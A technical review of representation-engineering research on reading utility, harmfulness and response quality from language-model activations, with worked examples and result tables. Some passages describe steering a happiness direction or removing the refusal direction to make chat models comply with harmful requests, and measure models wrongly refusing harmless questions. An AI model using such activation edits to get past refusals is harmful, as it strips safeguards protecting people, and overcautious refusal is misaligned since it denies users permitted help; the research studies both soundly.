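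Using more components improves accuracy but requires labels again. Between 10 and 50 components were often enough to get close to the best results, and with 300 the accuracy reached 81.84%, level with the fine-tuned ALBERT-xxlarge. Prompting may do better still. Freire and colleagues cite 88% accuracy for GPT-4 with elaborate prompts, but they describe this as a result on ETHICS without specifying the Utilitarianism task, so it may not be directly comparable.

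PCA on paired differences (paired mode) was expected to beat PCA on individual scenarios (single mode), because people find it easier to compare two situations than to rate one. The analogy is weaker than it looks, because the network processes each scenario separately in both modes, whereas a person can consider the two together. Paired mode can still produce a better direction, but the separate processing may be why the gain was so small.

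Larger models helped reliably only with many components. With 300 components, accuracy never fell as size increased within a model family, but with one component it sometimes did, notably among the DeBERTa models. A larger model may represent pleasantness more accurately, but if another property, such as topic, varies more across the scenarios, the first component will reflect that property instead. With 300 components, the labels can be used to find pleasantness even if it isn't the main source of variation. For the smallest models, whose activations have 384 dimensions, 300 components keep most of the space. The reliable trend therefore suggests that larger models contain more information about pleasantness, but it doesn't show that the information becomes easier to extract without labels.

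Freire and colleagues consider the trend with 300 components more representative because accuracy depended less on the prompt. That is reasonable for studying what models represent, but the erratic results with one component are more relevant to someone who wants a single direction found without labels.

### The reading vector against a plain prompt

Zou and colleagues report 81.0% accuracy for a utility reading vector, 85.0% for morality and 72.5% for power, in a summary that does not name the model. Their results for three sizes of LLaMA-2-Chat are more informative because they include a comparison with asking the model directly.

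Zou and colleagues prompt a model to rate how much happiness a scenario contains, using seven answers from "Very low" to "Very high". They assign the answers evenly spaced values from −1 to 1 and average these values, weighting each by the model's probability for that answer. If the probabilities are 60% for "High" (0.67) and 40% for "Somewhat high" (0.33), the scenario scores about 0.53. Calculating the score requires the model's output probabilities but not its activations. They then repeat the test after adding a randomly chosen level of happiness to the prompt as the user's misleading guess.

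The table shows the percentage of pairs ranked correctly, first with a neutral prompt and then with the misleading guess. The readings from activations are averages over 15 runs.

| Model | Prompting | Direction at the last token | Direction at "happiness" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 80.3 → 57.7 | 79.2 → 67.8 | 76.5 → 74.6 |
| 13B | 78.7 → 66.6 | 80.4 → 71.7 | 78.6 → 76.9 |
| 70B | 83.9 → 73.3 | 79.4 → 73.5 | 79.6 → 79.1 |

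With a neutral prompt, the direction has no clear advantage over prompting. It leads by 1.7 points for the 13-billion-parameter model and trails by 4.5 for the largest one. Prompting does better with the largest model, while the direction stays near 80% at every size. A developer who only wants to rank neutral descriptions could therefore prompt the model instead of reading its activations.

With the misleading guess, prompting loses between 10.6 and 22.6 points, leaving the smallest model not far above chance. The last-token reading also falls, and for the largest model it does no better than prompting. The reading at the word "happiness" loses at most 1.9 points. A plausible explanation is that the last token's activation prepares the model's reply, which the user's opinion influences, whereas the activation at "happiness" mainly reflects the scenario. The scenario comes first in the template,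 so the model has already processed it when it reaches that word.

This is the best evidence here that a direction can recover a judgement of utility that the model's output obscures. It is mainly useful when the text to be scored contains its own misleading claims about how pleasant something was, because a researcher who writes the whole prompt can leave such claims out. The advantage over prompting also shrinks as models get larger, from 16.9 points to 10.3 and then 5.8, so it may not be large in current models.

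*Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) independently repeated some of the readings on question-answering datasets and TruthfulQA. Most results agreed to within about one percentage point, but one reading-comprehension score for the 70-billion-parameter model fell from 72.1% to 62.7%. These checks concern truth and plausibility, so they support the method more than the utility figures.

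### Correlation, manipulation and termination

Zou and colleagues call the three tests in their comparison of estimators correlation, manipulation and termination.

A correlation test measures whether the projection score tracks the property. All the accuracies above are results of this kind.

A manipulation test changes the activation h to h + cv or h − cv, where v is the direction and c sets the strength, and checks whether behaviour changes accordingly. For utility, the model continued each half-finished scenario for 40 tokens under both changes. A trial counted as a success if a sentiment classifier rated the h + cv continuation more positive than the h − cv continuation.

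A termination test removes the component of the activation along v:

h′ = h − (v·h / ‖v‖²) v.

For the toy text A from earlier, h = (2, −1, 3), v = (0.6, 0, 0.8) and the projection score is 3.6. Subtracting 3.6v from h leaves (−0.16, −1, 0.12), which has a score of zero. If the network's utility judgments depend on the direction, removing it should lower their accuracy. Zou and colleagues also describe a recovery test, which removes a concept completely, puts back only the activity along the direction, and measures how much performance returns.

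A small example shows how logistic regression could rank the scenarios best and yet barely change what the model wrote. Suppose each activation has two numbers,

x₁ = s + 3n and x₂ = n,

where s is pleasantness and n is something irrelevant, such as formality. The direction (1, −3) gives x₁ − 3x₂ = s, a perfect reading. But suppose the later layers take pleasantness from x₁ alone and formality from x₂. Adding a vector of length 1 along (1, −3) then raises x₁ by only 0.32 and lowers x₂ by 0.95, so the text becomes much less formal and only slightly more pleasant. The difference in means between pleasant and unpleasant texts points along (1, 0) if formality is unrelated to pleasantness. It gives a noisier reading, since formality remains in the score, but a cleaner intervention. The same thing may have happened in LLaMA-2-Chat, although Zou and colleagues' tests don't establish the cause.

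A failed termination test is also ambiguous. Removing the direction between "Love" and "Hate" had little effect on accuracy, even though adding it changed the completions. The network may encode the same information along several directions, so that enough remains to maintain accuracy when one is removed.

The sentiment classifier in the manipulation test scores how positive the wording is, so a model that merely inserts cheerful adjectives would pass without producing a better situation for the person described. Human ratings of the events themselves, with the tone held constant, would be a stronger test. A successful intervention also does not establish where the network represents a concept. *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (2025) counts accurate reading combined with effective control as evidence that a direction represents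 a concept, but it also cites a criticism of inferring location from successful edits.

In a separate experiment, Zou and colleagues extracted a happiness direction from short scenarios about emotions and added it to LLaMA-2-Chat-13B while the model responded to harmful requests. Compliance rose from 0% to 100%, whereas adding a sadness direction left it at 0%. This result is a reason not to treat pleasantness as a proxy for goodness.

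### Combining utility with probability

If a model represents utility consistently, its readings should fit with its readings of related concepts. Zou and colleagues tested this with risk, which they define as expected loss:

Risk(s, a) = E[max(0, −U(s′))].

Here s is the current situation, a is an action, and the average is over possible outcomes s′, weighted by their probability given s and a. Outcomes with positive utility add nothing to the risk. For example, if an action has outcomes with utilities 2, −1 and −4 and probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, its risk is 0.3×1 + 0.2×4 = 1.1.

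For each situation and action, Vicuna-33B wrote the five most plausible consequences. Zou and colleagues then used directions from LLaMA-2-Chat-13B to read the utility and probability of each consequence, converted the probability scores into weights, and computed the risk. They compared the logarithm of this risk with the reading from a separate risk direction, extracted from 50 pairs of scenarios written by GPT-3.5. The two were clearly linearly correlated, particularly in the earlier layers.

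They take this as a sign of coherent internal concepts. The result does suggest that the readings belong to a common structure, but the risk direction may simply be detecting mostly unpleasant prospects. It would then correlate with the computed risk even if the probabilities contributed nothing. Repeating the calculation with equal weights for the five consequences would show how much the probabilities contribute.

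The formula also needs a zero point, which a ranking doesn't provide. The action above is riskier than one that leads for certain to a utility of −1, which has a risk of 1. Subtracting 1 from every utility keeps all outcomes in the same order but reverses this comparison, because the first action's risk becomes 0.3×2 + 0.2×5 = 1.6 and the second's becomes 2. With a reading vector, the zero depends on how the researcher normalises the activations, and therefore on the texts used for extraction. High accuracy on ETHICS pairs doesn't show that the zero is in the right place.

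### Utility in newer models

The figures from Freire and colleagues and from Zou and colleagues are for models from 2023 and earlier. Most studies of newer models use labels or measure something slightly different.

Xu, Rusnak and Kaplan (2026), in *Probing Ethical Framework Representations in Large Language Models*, trained logistic probes on ETHICS in six models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. In Llama-3.3-70B, accuracy levelled off at about 84% for utilitarianism, compared with 95% for virtue, where the task is to decide whether a character trait fits a scenario. The utilitarianism result is only slightly better than the 81.84% that Freire and colleagues got from a much older embedding model using labels. But the set-ups differ. Xu and colleagues put both scenarios in one prompt as options A and B, so their probe predicts which option is better and doesn't need a separate score for each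 situation. *Where Paths Split* (2026) also asks models which of two ETHICS situations is more pleasant, to find the attention heads that respond to the difference.

Xu and colleagues attribute the lower accuracy on utilitarianism to the difficulty of judging outcomes. Disagreement among labelers may also contribute. Their later checks showed that the probes partly rely on surface features of the benchmark's templates, so 84% may overstate how well the probes read pleasantness itself. Xu and colleagues also tested each probe on ethical frameworks it had not been trained on. The utilitarian and deontological (duty-based) probes transferred moderately well, but a probe for everyday moral judgements was close to chance on questions of justice. Confidence remained high even when transfer failed, so a developer could not use the score to detect that a probe was failing outside its domain.

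Most evidence from unsupervised methods comes from research on emotion. A typical experiment collects short stories about many emotions, averages the model's activations for each emotion, and runs PCA on the averages. *Emotions Where Art Thou* (2025) found that, across the models it studied, the first component strongly resembled valence, which is how positive or negative an emotion is. In *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* (2026), the first component alone correlated with valence at up to 0.89.

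Post-training doesn't seem to be necessary for such a direction. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026) examined 171 emotions in a version of Gemma without post-training. The first component accounted for 26.7% of the variance and ran from emotions such as "cheerful" and "kind" to "terrified" and "hysterical". People chose the emotions, but preference training can't have created the axis in this model.

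The strength of the direction varies between models. *A Shared Valence Axis Across Modern LLMs and Human EEG* (2026) wrote one story for each of nine emotions and generated 50 paraphrases of each. Across 14 models, the first component matched a behavioural measure of valence closely in all six sizes of Qwen3, less closely in Llama-4-Scout and Gemma-4, and not detectably in older small models such as Pythia. The direction also depends on the stories used to extract it. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026) compared Apertus 8B with Gemma-4-E4B and got cleaner valence directions in both from stories that Gemma had written. The direction changed between layers as well, so a vector extracted at one layer may not work at another.

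A valence direction could order the 171 emotions almost perfectly and still misorder many ETHICS pairs, so these correlations do not estimate accuracy on the ETHICS task. Averaging many stories about terror removes most of what distinguishes one from another, and terror is already far from cheerfulness. The ETHICS task requires ordering two individual texts, which may differ as little as an unwelcome text message and an unwelcome chaperone. Scoring the direction on the Hard Test, alongside the same model's prompted ratings, would measure more directly how well a current model's utility can be read without labels.

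## Directions for harmfulness, as distinct from refusal

Harmfulness is harder to isolate than pleasantness because chat models refuse most harmful requests and answer most harmless ones. A direction that separates the two kinds of request may therefore only show whether the model is about to refuse. A direction that only tracked refusal would repeat the model's mistakes. If the model wrongly refused to explain how to kill the lights in a room, the direction would score that question as harmful too.

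### The first harmfulness reading

Zou and colleagues looked for a harmfulness direction in Vicuna-13B, an open chat model. They took 64 harmful instructions from AdvBench, a public collection of harmful requests, and 64 benign ones from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations that ChatGPT users shared. They paired each harmful instruction with a benign one and ran PCA on the differences between their activations. The resulting reading vector classified more than 90% of held-out instructions correctly. The extraction used no preference labels, but the researchers knew from the datasets which instructions were harmful.

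Accuracy also stayed above 90% on prompts that led the model to comply with harmful requests. In the hardest of these conditions, Vicuna refused only 16% of harmful instructions. Recognising harm and refusing must therefore be at least partly separate, since the reading vector can't simply have been detecting the decision to refuse.

Adding the vector to the activations in that condition raised the refusal rate to 81%, while the share of benign instructions that Vicuna followed fell from 98% to 92%. The vector therefore influences refusal, but the experiment doesn't show whether it makes Vicuna represent requests as more harmful or triggers refusal directly.

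### The same contrast at two tokens

A chat model's input doesn't end with the user's last word. The chat format adds a few marker tokens that close the user's turn and open the model's. Both the last token of the instruction and the last marker can reflect the whole request. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, took one direction from each position:

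v_harm = μ_inst(harmful) − μ_inst(harmless)

v_refuse = μ_post(refused) − μ_post(accepted)

μ_inst is the average activation at the last token of the instruction, and μ_post is the average at the last marker after it. Each direction is a difference in mean activations at a single layer. Arditi and colleagues (2024) computed the refusal direction by contrasting harmful with harmless instructions at the later position.

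In practice, the two formulas use nearly the same requests, because the models refused 96–100% of the AdvBench instructions, so they differ mainly in which token they use. Zhao and colleagues propose that the model represents harmfulness by the end of the instruction and forms much of its refusal while processing the markers.

### Evidence that the directions differ

The most informative requests for separating harmfulness from refusal are harmful ones that the model accepts and harmless ones that it refuses. Zhao and colleagues averaged the activations of refused harmful requests and, separately, of accepted harmless ones, then checked which average these exceptions were closer to. At the end of the instruction, the exceptions were mostly closer to the average that matched their harmfulness, while at the last marker they were closer to the one that matched the model's behaviour. The pattern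 appeared in Llama-2-Chat-7B, Llama-3-Instruct-8B and Qwen2-Instruct-7B, though in Llama 2 the match with behaviour appeared only in later layers.

The directions also point different ways, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.1 in Llama 2. A value of 1 would mean they point the same way, and 0 that they are at right angles. But they were extracted at different tokens, so they might differ for reasons unrelated to refusal. Extracting directions for an unrelated property, such as sentiment, at both tokens would show how much token position contributes.

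*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) illustrates the problem in GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI. The harmfulness direction had a cosine of only 0.16 with the refusal direction taken from later in the prompt. When both directions came from the same token and overlapping sets of requests, the cosine was 0.977 after standardising the activations.

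Intervening on the activations is a more direct test. Adding either direction while a model processes harmless requests can make it refuse them. In Llama 3, the harmfulness direction raised the refusal rate to as much as 94% and the refusal direction raised it to 100%. Since both can cause refusals, Zhao and colleagues designed a task in which they should have opposite effects. After each request, they asked whether the request could cause harm, and the model should answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" if it couldn't. More perceived harm should push the answer towards "Certainly", while a stronger tendency to refuse should push it towards "No".

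On harmless requests, adding the harmfulness direction changed answers from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction mostly left them at "No". On harmful requests, subtracting the harmfulness direction produced "No", but subtracting the refusal direction did not. These results are consistent with harmfulness and refusal being separate properties. However, adding the refusal direction might slightly raise perceived harm while promoting the word "No" strongly enough to hide the change. Zhao and colleagues also added the harmfulness direction only before the question, but added the refusal direction at every token of the prompt because it had little effect when added only to the instruction.

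Reblitz-Richardson tried to repeat the harmfulness part of this experiment, with mixed results. The harmfulness direction changed 33% of answers in Qwen2.5-14B. In Llama-3.1-8B it changed 23% at first, but none in a stricter test that compared it with random directions of the same length. The causal evidence is therefore stronger for Qwen than for Llama.

The separation also depends on the layer. In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) extracted the harmfulness and refusal directions from 300 AdvBench requests and 300 harmless ones. In Llama-3.1-8B, the two directions were most similar around layer 12 of 32 and most distinct in the late layers. In Qwen-2.5-7B, their cosine similarity stayed between 0.05 and 0.17 through most of the network. With Mistral, Phi-3 and Gemma 2 added, the amount of separation in the prompt varied by model family.

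They also found exceptions to the pattern Zou and colleagues reported. Some prompts that led a model to comply lowered the refusal reading and left the harmfulness reading high, but others lowered the harmfulness reading. A model that complies with a harmful request may therefore not have represented it as harmful.

HARC is a training method based on the separation between harmfulness and refusal. It fine-tunes a model until harmful requests activate both directions and harmless ones activate neither. Across four tests, average compliance with harmful requests fell from 43% to 9% for Llama and from 63% to 13% for Qwen. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same data lowered compliance to 16% for Llama and 26% for Qwen, but the models then refused 24% and 34% of harmless questions containing alarming words. After HARC, they refused only about 3%. HARC also trains the model on the text of refusals, so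 the improvement doesn't come from the directions alone, but the comparison suggests that they contribute. Chua and colleagues had to re-extract the directions every 200 training steps because the model's activations gradually shifted out of alignment with the old ones.

The harmfulness and refusal directions may also have different origins. Reblitz-Richardson compared versions of OLMo-3-7B from different stages of training. The finished model's refusal direction had a cosine of only 0.155 (an angle of about 81 degrees) with the one extracted from the same requests before post-training. Directions that separate moral from neutral text changed less. They had nearly settled by the end of pretraining, and post-training rotated them by about 40 degrees. The refusal direction therefore seems to depend heavily on post-training, which often uses preference labels. The experiment did not track the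 harmfulness direction through training, and its history can't be inferred from the moral directions, because in GPT-OSS about 85% of the harmfulness direction lay outside the space they span.

### Alarming words and polite requests

A useful harmfulness score should be low for a harmless question that contains alarming words and high for a harmful request that is politely worded. XSTest, a set of harmless questions with words such as "kill" and "strangle", tests the first requirement. One of the questions is how to "strangle options" to make money, which refers to a financial strategy.

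Zhao and colleagues tested a classifier, Latent Guard, on such cases. It compares the activation at the end of the instruction with the average harmful and average harmless activations, and averages the result over all layers. It uses the same contrast as the harmfulness direction, but its score is not a single projection. The table shows the percentage of requests Latent Guard classified correctly. The figures in brackets are for Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to detect unsafe text.

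| Requests | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Qwen2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless questions that the model refused | 100.0 (84.4) | 78.5 (50.0) | 91.6 (50.0) |
| Harmful requests that the model accepted | 93.9 (45.5) | 59.3 (37.3) | 54.6 (59.4) |
| Harmful requests in persuasive wording that the model accepted | 41.6 (0.0) | 65.0 (6.8) | 75.0 (17.8) |

Latent Guard recognised most of the harmless questions that the models had wrongly refused, so it was not just repeating their refusals. But its harmless examples included other questions from XSTest, which made this test easier. Latent Guard did much better than Llama Guard on persuasive wording, but missed between a quarter and more than half of those requests. Each row contains only one kind of request, so a classifier that labelled everything harmful would score 100% in the last two rows and 0% in the first.

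*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) varied harmful content and alarming words separately and found that harmful content predicted refusal more strongly. The logistic regression coefficients were 5.12 for harmful content and 2.20 for alarming words.

A single direction may also fail to capture the many kinds of harm. When Zhao and colleagues extracted a separate direction for each risk category in Qwen2, the one for hate, harassment and violence had an average cosine of 0.6 with the others. The refusal directions for the same categories were much more alike, at 0.89. Subtracting the hate, harassment and violence direction changed the model's answer to "No" for all requests in that category. The direction for political campaigning did so for only 32%, and the average over all categories for 52%. The mix of harms in the data therefore affects what a general harmfulness direction measures.

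### How the datasets differ

The benign prompts matter as much as the harmful ones, because a difference in means includes every average difference between the two sets, whether in harm, topic or phrasing. Researchers usually pair AdvBench with ordinary instructions from ShareGPT, UltraChat or Alpaca. *INSEP* (2026) describes Alpaca as "topically distant" from harmful prompts and distinguishes it from benign prompts that match the harmful ones in content.

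Suppose one axis of the activations represents harm and another represents how much a text is about crime. If the harmful set averages 1 higher than the benign set on the first axis and 3 higher on the second, the difference in means has the direction (0.32, 0.95). A question about how detectives lift fingerprints, at (0, 3), then scores 2.85, while a request for insults to humiliate a classmate, at (1, 0), scores 0.32. The direction would separate the original datasets almost perfectly, since nearly everything about crime in them is also harmful. If the activations come from the last token of the instruction, the direction could even reflect punctuation when one dataset ends its requests with full stops and the other with question marks.

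*False Sense of Security* (2025) tested supervised probes for malicious requests and found that they relied mainly on trigger words and how instructions were phrased. The probes were poor at separating malicious from benign text once the experiment controlled for these patterns. The paper tested only trained classifiers, but nothing prevents a difference in means computed from the same datasets from picking up the same patterns.

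Results on unfamiliar text support this concern. Zhao and colleagues also tested Latent Guard on ToxicChat, a collection of real conversations. Averaging its accuracy on safe and unsafe messages gives 54% with Llama 2, 58% with Llama 3 and 57% with Qwen2, compared with 50% for guessing and 70% for Llama Guard. The Llama 2 version detected 73% of unsafe messages but also flagged 65% of safe ones. Latent Guard's averages are far below the 90% that Zou and colleagues obtained on held-out instructions, though the method and models differ.

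More varied examples may help. On a moderation dataset from OpenAI, the Qwen2 version detected between 20% and 51% of harmful texts, depending on the category. After Zhao and colleagues added a small number of harmful examples from that dataset, it detected between 83% and 95%. The comparison doesn't include safe texts, so some of the gain may have come from classifying more text as harmful, whether or not it was.

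Harmfulness directions may transfer better between languages than between datasets. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) computes a separate difference in means for each language, including languages that make up less than 0.1% of a large web archive. It attributes safety failures in these languages to models not acting on their internal representations of harm.

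Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, found that two models' refusal rates across prompts correlated at 0.98 when the models shared a pretraining run, but at 0.81 when they shared only the training data. Researchers who study refusal in one model should therefore repeat the experiment on others to test whether the results transfer, even if the training data is identical.

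### From requests to responses

A reward signal has to score responses, and a direction that recognises harmful requests may not do this well. As a simplification, suppose that the activation at the end of a response is the sum of one part from the request, a(q), and one from the response, b(r). For two responses to the same request, the difference in scores along v is

v·(a(q) + b(r₁)) − v·(a(q) + b(r₂)) = v·(b(r₁) − b(r₂)).

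The request's contribution cancels, but it was the only part used to choose v, so the extraction does not ensure that v orders the remaining parts correctly.

Comparisons across requests have the opposite problem. Say a harmful request adds 5 to the score, a harmless request adds nothing, a safe response subtracts 1 and a harmful response adds 1. A safe response to a harmful request then scores 4, while a harmful response to a harmless request scores 1. The direction would rank the safe response as more harmful because of the request it answers.

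Certain words can also raise the reading when a response is harmless. Zou and colleagues extracted an immorality direction from everyday moral scenarios and applied it while a version of Vicuna-33B generated text. The reading rose when the output described threatening children as an option, but also at the words "use the gun" in benign output. They suggest that the phrase is strongly associated with immoral behaviour and that the reading may not reflect intent. A safe reply that names a danger to warn against it could produce the same error.

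One remedy is to extract the direction from responses in the first place. Chua and colleagues did this by averaging activations over the first 32 tokens of three kinds of response. Harmful responses came from the model with its refusal direction removed, refusals came from the unmodified model on the same requests, and benign responses answered safe requests. Writing h̄ for each average, the two directions are

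u_harm = h̄_harmful − h̄_benign

u_refuse = h̄_refusal − h̄_harmful,

each scaled to length 1. The harmfulness reading was often high during a harmful response even when it had been low at the end of the request. Reading the response can therefore reveal harm that a reading of the request misses. The two readings are far from interchangeable, however. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the harmfulness directions from requests and responses had a cosine of only 0.19 at layer 12 and 0.31 at layer 27.

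At layer 27, the cosine between the harmfulness direction, u_harm, and u_refuse was 0.27 in Llama and 0.69 in Qwen. If these published values are signed rather than absolute, moving from the average harmful response to the average refusal increases the score along u_harm, so the average refusal would score as more harmful than the average harmful response.

A toy example shows how this can happen. If the averages are (0, 0) for benign responses, (4, 0) for harmful ones and (5, 3) for refusals, then u_harm is (1, 0) and the three scores are 0, 4 and 5. The direction separates harmful from benign responses, but refusals score highest. A likely reason is that the harmful and benign responses answer different requests, so u_harm partly measures whether the conversation concerns something harmful. Refusals also occur in such conversations and often mention the harm requested. The calculation compares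 averages, so individual pairs could rank differently.

Reversing u_refuse would give a score that is higher for harmful responses than for refusals to the same requests, at least on average. But the responses contrasted to find u_refuse include no answers that are both helpful and safe. If someone asked which cleaning products make a poisonous gas, a good response might explain which ones to keep apart. A flat refusal could score better than that answer on u_refuse alone, because the score measures resemblance to a refusal.

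## Ranking responses by quality without labels

To rank a useful safety warning above a flat refusal, a score has to measure how well each response serves the user's request. The standard for quality also depends on the task, since a summary should be faithful while a story may need to be surprising, so Maiya and colleagues state the standard in the prompt. Their study is the main evidence that a direction found without labels can rank texts by quality.

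### The comparison prompt

Both prompts in each of their contrast pairs contain a question comparing two candidates, such as "Which summary is more coherent?", but each prompt names a different candidate as the answer. If the standard for comparison is vague, the prompt also defines it. For example, a coherent news summary is defined as one whose sentences fit together and make sense as a whole.

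The researchers read the activation at the number of the named choice, after the last layer and before the final normalisation. If the resulting answer direction has the right sign, a positive score along it means Choice 1 and a negative score means Choice 2.

Centring the activations also corrects for some position bias. If a model favours Choice 1 by the same amount in every pair, that bias is part of the average difference, so subtracting the average removes it. Bias that varies with the texts would remain.

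Maiya and colleagues do not say how they chose the direction's sign. They must have fixed it, because a probe with an F1 score of 0.99 would score close to 0.01 with the sign reversed, and their results contain no such reversals. *On LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (2025) chooses the sign using programs labeled correct or incorrect. A comparison with an obvious answer, such as a fluent summary against a scrambled copy of it, might determine the sign without preference labels.

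### Results against prompts and trained probes

Maiya and colleagues tested 15 models from four families (Llama 3.1, Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Mistral), with 0.5 to 123 billion parameters. Three of their six main datasets concern text quality. NEWSROOM and SummEval contain summaries, and HANNA contains short stories. All three include human ratings for features such as coherence, which the researchers converted into pairwise comparisons. The other three datasets concern common sense. The task in ROCStories is to pick the ending that fits a story, in MCTACO to pick the more sensible answer to a question about a passage, and in CaTeRS to pick which of two events in a jumbled story came first. The researchers fitted each probe on a random half of a dataset and tested it on the other half.

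The baseline asked the same model the same question and compared its probabilities for "1" and "2", averaged over both orders of the candidates. The unsupervised probes agreed with the human labels better than this calibrated prompting did in every case except the smallest Qwen model. A small model's probe almost always beat prompting a much larger model from the same family. However, the baseline makes the model answer immediately, so these results don't show that the probe would beat a judge that reasons first.

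MT-Bench, a set of multi-turn questions with pairs of chatbot answers, is the dataset closest to how reward models are normally used. Supervised and unsupervised probes both reached an F1 score of roughly 0.8 against the majority vote of a human panel, whose members agreed 80% of the time.

The two figures are similar but measure different things. If each judge independently picks the better answer with probability p, two judges agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². For 80% agreement, p must be about 0.89, so on this simple model a single judge would find the better answer more often than the probe does. But this conclusion depends on how one measures agreement. *Opening LLM Judges* (Mukherjee and Sitaram, 2026) reports human agreement on MT-Bench of only 64.6%, perhaps because it treats ties differently. That would make p about 0.77, roughly equal to the probe's accuracy.

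On the six main datasets, supervised probes trained on 5,000 examples beat the unsupervised ones, and for Gemma 2 they also beat fine-tuning the whole model on the same number of examples. The improvement over unsupervised probes was larger for text quality than for common sense. Maiya and colleagues attribute this to subjectivity, since raters may have their own standards for "engaging" or "surprising", which a model can learn only from their labels. If so, the unsupervised probe falls short partly because it relies on the model's representation of these qualities, which may differ from the raters' standards.

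### One direction for six datasets

Maiya and colleagues next took probes fitted to one dataset and tested them on the other five, using Llama 3.1 70B. The table gives the F1 score on each test set, or a range where the score depended on the training set.

| Test set | Unsupervised probes from the other sets | Supervised probes from the other sets |
|---|---|---|
| NEWSROOM | 0.77 | 0.63–0.78 |
| SummEval | 0.76 | 0.58–0.77 |
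| HANNA | 0.70–0.71 | 0.59–0.71 |
| ROCStories | 0.98–0.99 | 0.71–0.99 |
| MCTACO | 0.95 | 0.67–0.96 |
| CaTeRS | 0.78 | 0.62–0.77 |

The unsupervised scores depend almost entirely on the test set. For example, a probe fitted to comparisons of short stories ranks news summaries just as well as a probe fitted to questions about the order of events.

A likely explanation is that PCA finds the same answer direction every time, and the question in the prompt sets the standard of quality. The direction then shows which choice the model treats as correct, whatever the question. This is an inference from the table, but CaTeRS supports it. Happening first doesn't make an event better, so a direction that measured text quality would probably not rank the events in that dataset correctly.

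The explanation also accounts for the constant rows. Let m be the share of pairs on which the model's answer matches the human label, and r the share on which the direction reads the model's answer correctly. If the two kinds of error are independent,

accuracy = rm + (1 − r)(1 − m).

When r is close to 1, accuracy is close to m, which depends on the model and the test set but not on where the direction came from. On this reading, Llama's rankings differ from the human raters' on nearly 30% of the HANNA pairs. No choice of training texts would remove that disagreement, though a clearer question or a better model might.

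The results in the supervised column also fit this account. Supervised probes trained on ROCStories or MCTACO transferred about as well as the unsupervised ones, scoring within 0.02 of them on every test set. On those two datasets, the human labels almost always match the answer direction, so a probe that learns the labels also learns the model's answers. On the other four, the labels disagree with the answer direction on 22–30% of pairs, and a supervised probe can learn patterns specific to particular raters or texts that don't transfer. Mukherjee and Sitaram also found that supervised probes transferred poorly. When they held out each of eight benchmarks in turn and trained on the rest, the probe beat the judge's own verdict on only one.

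Two directions can differ greatly and still produce the same ranking. Most unsupervised directions had a cosine similarity above 0.7 in magnitude, while the supervised ones had similarities close to zero, even though some of them gave almost identical scores. Suppose activations take values around ±100 on one axis and ±0.1 on another. The directions (1, 0) and (1, 10) have a cosine of only 0.1, yet their scores always have the same sign, because the second axis changes a score of about 100 by at most 1. A supervised probe can put large weights on axes along which the activations hardly vary, whereas PCA finds the axis with the most variation.

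### Does the model use this direction?

Maiya and colleagues also ran a termination test, in which they removed the probe directions from the last token's activation at every layer and asked the models for verdicts on MT-Bench again. Across five Gemma and Llama models, the change in F1 score ranged from −0.01 to +0.03. They take this as evidence that the models do not use the directions when they evaluate answers.

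One explanation they offer is that several directions carry the same information. Another is that the probe reads the activation at "1" or "2", after the number is in the text, whereas the model produces its own verdict one token earlier. The direction may therefore register whether a stated answer is right without helping to produce an answer. This would not change the interpretation of the transfer results, but it would undermine any claim that the probe shows how the model judges.

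The direction might also represent something simpler, such as whether the number was the one the model predicted. The probe would then mostly reproduce the model's own choice. Its advantage over calibrated prompting suggests that it does more than this, and one could check by examining the pairs on which the two methods disagree. Another experiment could keep the same texts but ask which is less coherent. A direction that represents the answer should then favour the other text. If the score still favoured the more coherent text, the direction would be measuring coherence, or something that accompanies it, rather than the answer.

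Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues (2026) give causal evidence for a judgement process shared across tasks in *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*. They took pairs of prompts that should receive different ratings and traced which connections inside five models caused the difference. The tasks included judging grammar, sentence similarity, restaurant reviews and chatbot answers. In 21 of 25 model-task combinations, restoring at most 200 connections recovered nearly all of the difference in ratings. Different tasks shared many components, mainly in the middle and later layers, and disabling these shared components made judgement collapse.

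Feldhus and colleagues also found a single direction at one attention head of Gemma-3-12B that could raise a similarity rating from 3 to 4. It is therefore plausible that a model uses a common internal judgement to answer many questions. But they found this direction by intervening on the model, and nobody has shown that it matches the principal component that Maiya and colleagues extracted. The intervention method also recovered almost none of the rating difference for Gemma-3-12B on chatbot answers, the task that matters most here.

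### Adversarial answers and length

LLMBar is a benchmark of instruction following whose adversarial subsets pair a correct answer with a worse one that looks better. Maiya and colleagues fitted probes to its ordinary subsets and tested them on the adversarial ones. Prompting and both kinds of probe were less accurate on the adversarial subsets, but for Llama 3.1 70B, the probes lost less accuracy than prompting on all but one of them.

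Mukherjee and Sitaram studied the same problem in 50 open models that act as judges, using probes trained on human labels. The table shows average percentage accuracy on eight benchmarks. The second column is for a classifier that uses only response lengths.

| Benchmark | Length alone | Judge's verdict, averaged over both orders | Supervised probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | 96 | 68.4 | 90.7 |
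| LLMBar (adversarial) | 80 | 45.6 | 84.6 |
| RewardBench (easy) | 77 | 81.5 | 87.9 |
| MT-Bench | 62 | 69.7 | 75.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | 59 | 61.6 | 63.1 |
| JudgeBench | 52 | 54.5 | 54.8 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 51 | 60.8 | 64.7 |
| HH-RLHF | 49 | 58.2 | 55.5 |

The probe's two large gains were on the benchmarks where length best predicts the label. Length does not explain all of the gain on LLMBar, because the probe still reached 68.6% after the researchers removed the influence of length and eight other surface features, compared with 50.7% with shuffled labels. On the other six benchmarks, the probe gained at most 6.4 points over the averaged verdict, and it lost 2.7 points on HH-RLHF.

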